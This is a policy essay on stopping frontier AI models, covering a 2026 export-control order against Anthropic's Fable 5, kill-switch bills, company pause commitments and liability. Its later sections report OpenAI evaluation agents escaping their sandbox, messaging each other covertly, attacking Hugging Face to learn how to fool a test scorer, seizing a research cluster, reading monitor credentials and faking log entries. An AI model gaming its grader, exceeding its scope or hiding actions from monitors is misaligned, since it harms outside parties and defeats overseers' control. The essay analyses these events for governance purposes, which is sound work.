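Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, and used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it completely. Transformer inferred this motive, but it fits an official's remark to Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

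Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so most had a substitute. But if its foreign employees could no longer use the affected models, Anthropic might have lacked some of the researchers it needed to fix whatever was wrong. Rozenshtein raises the same problem about export controls on model weights.

### The evidence and the legal basis

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak of Fable 5. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which a user asks the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

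The government's supporters described a much worse problem. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic refused when the government asked it to fix the problem or pull the model before resorting to export controls. The jailbreak had come from a "trusted partner", and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies that partner as Amazon. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

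Both accounts could be partly true. A jailbreak demonstrated on minor flaws might also work on serious ones, and officials may have worried about what a skilled attacker could do with it. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a stronger reply, because withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented very little if GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a jailbreak. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, which is hard to reconcile with the fear of a cyberweapon.

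The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

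The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But it restricted people from every foreign country, and the department didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without ever receiving the weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it wrote that the mere possibility of access to technology isn't a release of it.

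The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished programs. Rozenshtein is somewhat more favorable to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. He also thinks some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology, which would be a clearer reason to block those answers than to block the whole model.

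Anthropic complied with the June order, but Legion Legaltech, a user of the models, challenged it in court on June 23. If another company refused to comply and a court agreed with the critics, the government could find during a real emergency that it had no power to stop a hosted model with an export control. An export control is therefore a poor substitute for a law written for the purpose, even if the June order was justified.

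### How the order ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the order, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

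Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. These are sensible commitments, but a company that is losing customers every day has a weak bargaining position, and the promise about future models went well beyond the jailbreak. The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of pressure by requiring each order to list the conditions for lifting it and requiring the Secretary to lift it once the company met them.

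Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases and objected mainly to the process. It wanted the power to rest on a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since no company can prevent every jailbreak. That is a persuasive objection to an industry-wide rule, but it doesn't establish that this particular jailbreak was harmless.

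The government's existing dispute with Anthropic made the order harder to trust. The government had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic was still fighting a Pentagon ban in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Officials may have had a real security concern, but with so little published evidence, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was retaliation.

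Neither bill would have given the government an easy way to issue the same order. A user's jailbreak probably isn't a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the model didn't conceal anything or pursue its own goal. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cyberweapon might qualify as an imminent catastrophic risk, but a few known minor flaws wouldn't. Anthropic would have received a written basis for the order and, unless the danger was too urgent, a chance to fix the problem first. But the hearing process can take 40 days and the June controls lasted only 18, so they might have ended before a hearing produced a decision.

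The FRONTIER Act would also be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an order issued any other way. But this provision might not have stopped the June order, which cited military-intelligence uses. An official could cite another legal ground without mentioning catastrophe. A court might look past the wording to the real reason, but the company would have to comply or risk penalties until the court ruled.

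### What Anthropic's compliance shows about switches

The June order is good evidence that a cooperative company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even if no law required it to prepare. For released models, the government can therefore expect an order to work in many cases without a kill-switch mandate.

Fable 5's withdrawal is much weaker evidence that companies can halt a model completely. The order concerned foreigners' access, so it did not require Anthropic to stop running the models for its American staff. Fable 5 also did not interfere with the withdrawal, so the case did not test whether a company can stop a model that resists. An unreleased model has no paying customers to cut off, so stopping it means finding and ending every job that uses it on the company's own computers. A company that is very good at closing accounts might still be slow at this.

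The time from letter to withdrawal also leaves out the earlier period in which the government received a report, formed a view and argued with Anthropic. If the model had needed only six hours to do serious damage, as in the earlier example, the damage would probably have come before the letter. An order power could reduce this delay by giving one official clear authority, but the official would still need convincing evidence.

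### Responses short of a full stop

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes how a developer could prepare narrower responses than the one Anthropic had to use. It covers hosted models and draws on how companies respond to cyberattacks.

The responses that O'Brien, Ee and Williams propose range from restricting particular users to shutting the model down completely. In between, a developer can limit how often people use the model, what it can do and what they can use it for. The process has four stages: preparing, monitoring for danger, carrying out the response, and recovering afterwards. They recommend that developers keep control of access to their models, maintain a team for this work, and get customers to accept in advance that a response may interrupt their service. Without that agreement, a company that needs to restrict a model may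 hesitate because doing so would break its contracts.

The AI Kill Switch Act's optional framework contains a similar range. Each response needs different preparation:

| Response | When it is useful | What the company needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend certain users | A few customers are dangerous | Reliable identification, and a way to spot them when they open new accounts |
| Admit only approved users | Many customers could exploit the same weakness | A list of vetted organizations, with staff who can be reached |
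| Slow the model | Damage increases with use | Limits that also apply to internal use, and a list of services that need priority |
| Disable a capability | The danger depends on one tool, such as web access | A separate control for each tool, and tests of whether the model can get around it |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault is new | A working copy of the old version, chips to run it on, and customers who have tested it |
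| Stop the model | Milder measures may not contain the danger | Controls that the model can't reach, and fallback arrangements for essential services |

The June case shows how much preparation matters. Anthropic could not practically exclude every foreigner on a Friday evening, but two weeks later it could admit about 100 approved organizations, partly because listing 100 organizations is easier than identifying millions of individuals. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on that list before the launch, hospitals or power companies on it might have kept access throughout. Anthropic would still have had to deal with those organizations' foreign employees, unless the order exempted them.

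Returning to an earlier version requires spare capacity. If the new model handles 80% of a company's requests and the old one handles 20%, moving everyone back would increase the old model's load fivefold. The company could reuse the new model's chips, but only if it had prepared the software and kept the old weights ready to load. Customers may also have built products that depend on the new model's abilities. An older model helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, switching to one of them would have done little to address the government's concern.

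Slowing a model can give staff more time to respond. If an agent needs six hours of computation to break into a system, running it at a tenth of its normal speed would stretch this to 60 hours. Staff who needed six and a half hours to notice the danger and act would then have plenty of time, provided the speed limit was in place from the start. Slowing the model wouldn't help if the agent had already started an ordinary program on someone else's computer, because that program would continue at full speed.

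### Whether milder corrections can replace a stop

The best argument for graduated corrections is that people will use them sooner. Suppose a danger would cause $1 billion of damage, and stopping the model completely would prevent all of it but cost customers $50 million. If a company compares only the expected costs, stopping the model is worthwhile when the danger is more than 5% likely. If slowing the model would prevent half the damage and cost only $5 million, slowing it is worthwhile when the danger is more than 1% likely, so the company could respond to much weaker evidence.

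A full stop is better than slowing down when the danger is more than 9% likely to be real. If *p* is that probability, the expected benefit in millions of dollars is 1,000*p* − 50 from stopping and 500*p* − 5 from slowing. At 50%, stopping is worth $450 million and slowing $245 million. A company that could only slow down would give up $205 million of expected benefit and still face a large chance of disaster.

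Having more options also has a drawback. In the example, the milder measure raises the point at which the company should stop from 5% to 9%. That is sensible if the company's estimates are right. But if staff underestimate the danger, or managers treat slowing the model as proof that they have dealt with it, the milder measure may delay a necessary stop. A fixed time limit would help. For example, the restriction could become a full stop after two hours unless a named person reviewed the evidence and decided otherwise.

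Some corrections milder than a shutdown still require the ability to stop a model. A company has to halt the new version to return everyone to an earlier one. If an agent resists having its web access disabled, the company may have to stop it first and restart it without the tool. But suspending one customer requires only control over accounts, so a company could be good at that and still have no reliable way to halt the model.

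A full stop is also the only option left when a narrower correction isn't ready, as was the case for Anthropic in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary might likewise order a company to restrict a few people or uses, and the company might have to withdraw the model completely to comply. If it couldn't do that either, as might happen with an internal model that had escaped its sandbox, the model would keep running despite the order.

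## Would developers stop their own models without being ordered to?

A developer is usually the first to learn that its model is dangerous. If the model runs on servers the developer controls, the developer could stop it before any official had read a report. In an earlier example, a company was assumed to stop its model in 80% of the dangerous situations it notices. The real figure depends on what the company expects to lose by stopping or by continuing, and on what it has promised.

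### What a developer gains and loses

In the example from the June order, stopping a model cost $50 million and prevented $1 billion of damage, so it was worthwhile if the danger was more than 5% likely. Suppose the company bears the full $50 million but expects to pay for only $200 million of the damage, because many victims won't sue or can't prove their case. Stopping then saves the company money only if the danger is more than 25% likely. If the likelihood is between 5% and 25%, the company would profit from running a model that it ought to stop.

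A developer that stops its own model loses ground to competitors as well as sales. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei estimates only a few months often separate the leading American AI companies. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it in a six-week pause. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

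But a company that keeps its model running risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. The fear of losing customers is strongest when the customers are the victims. A hospital whose records a model has deleted will probably look for another supplier, but if the model breaks into a stranger's website, the hospital isn't harmed and may never hear of it. The prospect of regulation might lead a company to stop a model to show that it can regulate itself, or to hide an incident from lawmakers.

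### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can try to settle this question before it has a valuable model to protect. Anthropic tried to do so in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, quotes the original policy as saying that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities advanced faster than the safeguards.

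Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a deployed model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not provide, even as a stopgap, the company would withdraw it and substitute a less capable one, which amounted to a promise to use a kill switch. But the policy let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer was already creating a similar danger without equivalent safeguards.

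Anthropic dropped the general commitment in Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the company promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The term roughly means AI that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has doubled the pace of AI progress.

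- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

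Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the managers facing the commercial pressure would make that decision. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, the first promise will rarely apply.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold for accelerating AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones. That finding alone doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything, because Anthropic would also need clear evidence about its competitors.

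Anthropic justified the change by saying that the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while the others carried on, it argued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

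The argument that one company's stopping would not reduce the overall risk could be right, but only if its absence made the others considerably more dangerous. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.6%. If one company stops for good and the risk from each of the others stays the same, the total falls to 7.8%. The risk from each remaining company would have to rise to about 2.5% to cancel that benefit. A company might have that much influence through its research and example, but it is unlikely to lose this influence in a pause of a few weeks.

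The argument also concerns the pace of a whole development program. It is a poor reason to keep running one model that has started breaking into other people's computers, because halting that model for a day would barely affect the race.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional commitment "massive" and argued that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional. The old policy had an escape clause, so the change is somewhat smaller than that. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now mostly needs a special reason to stop when safeguards are inadequate, whereas before it needed one to continue.

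Breaking the policy might not have legal consequences either, because Anthropic addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. If Calvin is right, the state probably couldn't penalize Anthropic for breaking a promise about internal models that it made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

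OpenAI made a broader promise in September 2026. It said it would respond appropriately if it found that proceeding posed an unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. This promise doesn't depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control:

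- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the text leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method for testing models.

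None of the four layers requires a shutdown capability or specifies when a company must stop a model. The duty to fix problems could lead to a stop, but a company could also keep the model running while its engineers worked on a patch. The board committee may be the most useful layer because directors can overrule a chief executive who doesn't want to lose sales, but only if they hear of the danger in time. A committee that meets every few months would be too slow to stop a model that can do serious damage in six hours.

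### The pauses of 2026

The companies' conduct is better evidence than their promises. Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026 without a government order.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until August 28 | Smaller training runs, evaluations and some other research |
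| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorized actions by its models | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training | Less risky training |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | 11 days | Attempts by AI agents to break the company's defenses |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | The public release planned for October | Open-ended | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
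| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Initial training of the next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and existing products |

OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face attack was broader than the two-week pause. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any task that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. On August 18, much of the work on Astra was still waiting for stronger isolation.

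OpenAI also made pausing the default. It aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so they don't have to prove that the danger is real before they stop a profitable project. The decision should come within an hour of the first sign, leaving about five hours to halt a model that needs six to do serious damage. The monitoring is expensive because it uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers.

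Anthropic announced its own summer pause about two weeks after OpenAI's. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5. In an August 31 post, the company said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and had also halted outside cyber evaluations.

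OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its sandboxes. Some succeeded, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

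The pause therefore made OpenAI better at stopping a model, but the company alone decided when the improvements were sufficient. Three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described other weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

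Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The decision came during the September pause. Shelving the release is better evidence of restraint than pausing training, because it delayed a product that OpenAI could have sold within weeks. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and they could still buy GPT-6 Astra.

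### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and Amodei denied that any incident had caused the delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

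Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Under a new rule, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety work during that time.

Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It accepts that some delay probably occurred, since the company also disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Even so, Anthropic decides when the improvements are good enough, so it can lengthen or shorten a pause. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a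 "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's postponement of a training run is good evidence that the company will sometimes slow down before anything has gone wrong. It is weaker evidence that the company would halt a running model, because postponing training doesn't require a kill switch or take a service away from customers.

### How much pressure did the companies resist?

The public hears when companies stop, but usually not when they notice a danger and carry on. If a company announces four pauses, outsiders can't tell whether it faced five situations that called for a pause and stopped 80% of the time, or faced 40 and stopped 10% of the time. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki incident is a reason not to assume that there are few undisclosed cases.

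Most of the known pauses also required fairly little sacrifice from developers. They lasted days or weeks and mainly affected training and internal research. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in the same summer, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. Both companies were under intense scrutiny from Congress and the press, which gave them more reason than usual to pause.

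The dispute over Fable 5 in June was a harder test because the model was already on sale. If David Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw it when officials asked. The company may have been right that the danger was minor, but a company that doesn't want to stop will often believe this, and its judgment becomes less reliable the more it has to lose.

The best evidence that developers would stop on their own is Anthropic's delay of Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead of several months. Mowshowitz accepts that this and other decisions set Anthropic back, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left it little choice. Amodei also said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude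 model by roughly six months because it was unsure of the technology's safety, though it had no customers to lose at the time.

Commercial pressure has grown since then. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, according to UA.News, and its new shareholders expect a return. They didn't seem to mind the November delay. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day. Shareholders might react differently if Anthropic withdrew its best-selling model for three months while OpenAI kept selling a similar one. None of the 2026 pauses involved a loss of that kind. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that all companies comply.

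### Liability for the damage

Lawsuits could change companies' incentives without an official having to decide anything. If a company had to pay for all the harm its model caused, it would stop the model whenever stopping was worthwhile for society as a whole.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why liability can fail to deter a company. A company can't pay more than it has, so damages beyond that point don't deter it. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a delay costing $500 million would remove the danger. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion, its expected liability is only $100 million, and it could expect to save $400 million by skipping the delay.

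Shavell also considered the chance that a company escapes a lawsuit. If victims could trace the disaster to the company only half the time, its expected liability would fall to $50 million. But he thought liability had an advantage where companies know more about the risks than regulators do, as they do with frontier AI. Liability therefore suits moderate harms that victims can trace, such as a break-in at a company that keeps good records, but it deters much less when a disaster would bankrupt the developer.

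Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, tries to solve this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would hold developers strictly liable for harm from some dangerous AI activities, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He would also require liability insurance and, most unusually, add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a disaster too large for any lawsuit to compensate.

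Continuing the example, suppose that for every $1 trillion disaster there are ten smaller accidents with the same cause, each doing $100 million of damage. After the disaster, $900 billion would go unpaid. To make up for this, courts would have to add $90 billion to the damages for each small accident. The company could still pay that, and the threat would give it a strong reason to stop the model before the first small accident.

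American courts would probably not allow such an award. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, which would limit this one to about $900 million. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. Weil's proposal also depends on warning accidents, because if the first accident is the disaster, there is no earlier case in which to collect the money.

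In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Cristian Trout (2024) proposes that the government make developers pay in advance for protection against claims too large to insure privately. The fees would be collected before any accident, but they would depend on experts' uncertain estimates of each company's risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung (2024), treats liability as a complement to regulation. That seems more realistic than relying on liability alone, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and can't halt a model within hours.

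Like a reporting duty, liability can discourage a developer from checking its model for problems, because a developer that sees a warning and keeps the model running gives a future plaintiff strong evidence of recklessness. A liability law would therefore also work better alongside a duty to monitor.

### What insurers cover

An insurer that expected to pay for AI disasters would have good reason to demand a working shutdown procedure, just as a fire insurer may insist on sprinklers. So far, many insurers have tried to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let an insurer refuse claims under a business's general liability policy for injury or damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors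 and professional mistakes.

Some specialist firms sell insurance for AI. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded to insure AI agents, combines cover of up to $50 million with a safety standard and audits. These products are mostly for businesses that sell or use AI tools, whose likely losses are far smaller than a frontier developer's.

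The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money for claims. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. An insurer that owes the same $300 million for a large accident as for a catastrophe will charge for the chance of either, but not for the extra damage a catastrophe would do.

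The American nuclear industry has a partial solution, in which every reactor operator contributes to a shared pool when an accident costs more than the reactor's own insurance covers. The pool can reach about $16 billion. A similar pool for frontier AI would be too small to cover the worst disasters, but it would give each developer a financial reason to ask whether its rivals could stop their models, and developers have the expertise to judge the answers.

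## Which measures would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Measures that apply only once a product is on sale would therefore have been unlikely to stop it.

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the three researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They studied the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of who noticed what inside the company comes from OpenAI itself.

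### What happened

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI turned off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and many of those were probably impossible.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without access to the internet. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave one another messages, and got online. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for useful information about the test. OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, although the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get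 around.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Dubach puts the number of recovered actions at 17,613. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Harm to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test or a related one.

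| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet | A team at OpenAI sees an agent doing both |
| June 27 | An alarm goes off inside OpenAI | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents overload a shared internal server | OpenAI finds signs of a takeover and shuts the server down |
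| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | – |
| July 8 | Agents get online again and set up a new message board | OpenAI learns of this only later |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It doesn't know which model was involved |
| July 19 | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the runs |
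| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and blocks new runs | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. The company fixed the weaknesses, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The attack began on a Saturday, so this change suggests that the weekend delayed the response, although the company did not say so.

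Hugging Face probably cut off an attack that was already weakening. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its systems, but Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of every central coordinator they identified. Hugging Face also couldn't stop the agents themselves. Between July 13 and July 19, agents turned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

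### Would a kill switch have helped?

OpenAI could stop the evaluation once it decided to. On July 19, the alarm went off at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. A model trying to keep running might have used those credentials to hide its activity from staff, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that these agents tried to.

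OpenAI took much longer to shut down every copy of the model. Its staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found one more version and shut that down too. The company is now building a tool to halt evaluations everywhere by task, agent or type of work, so it probably had no such tool in July. A kill-switch law that covered internal models might have forced OpenAI to build one earlier and shortened the ten days this took.

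A kill switch wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the agents between July 8 and July 13. Stopping a model takes five steps, and the failure came at noticing the problem, which has to happen before anyone can halt the model. OpenAI already used software to read the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and of most of its internal programming agents, but it didn't use this monitoring on the evaluations involved in the attack.

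OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If staff had then taken five and a half hours to respond, as they did on July 19, they would have had at least 18 hours to spare. But this is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the monitors may do worse on unfamiliar behavior. An alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop a run, since they received one on June 27 and let the run continue.

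### Was this "structured testing"?

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have treated the attack as a covered incident, because the text before the U.S. House of Representatives excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and ExploitGym is a structured test with fixed tasks and a scorer.

OpenAI could argue that the agents never left the test, because they were still trying to pass it when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument. It defines red-teaming as structured testing that meets several further conditions, including a controlled environment. The bill wouldn't need to add that condition if all structured testing had to be controlled, so "other structured testing" seems to include tests without working controls.

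The government could reply that the exclusion depends on where the agents acted, not why. The test consisted of assigned programs in a sandbox. Hugging Face's servers weren't part of it, and the company hadn't agreed to take part. This reading better fits the exclusion's likely purpose, since a developer should be free to provoke bad behavior on its own computers but not on someone else's. But OpenAI has the better argument from the wording, so a court could decide either way.

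Even under the government's reading, the attack would have to be one of the bill's four kinds of incident. The attack killed nobody, and neither company has published a damage estimate near $100 million. Loss of control fits best, because the agents pursued a goal OpenAI hadn't intended. Concealment from a monitor is more doubtful. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they studied had faked some entries, mostly as small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which may not count as a "monitoring mechanism".

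In May, an agent used someone else's Hugging Face access token during a training run. The exclusion wouldn't cover this because it applies only to testing. If the Act covers internal models at all, OpenAI might have had to report that minor intrusion but not the attack in July. Congress could fix this inconsistency by ending the exclusion as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test without the system owner's permission.

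### Starting with fewer agents

Ordinary staged deployment wouldn't have applied to the research model, since OpenAI had no plans to release it publicly. GPT-5.6 Sol was released on July 9, but the Sol agents in the attack came from the internal evaluation, so delaying the release wouldn't have stopped them.

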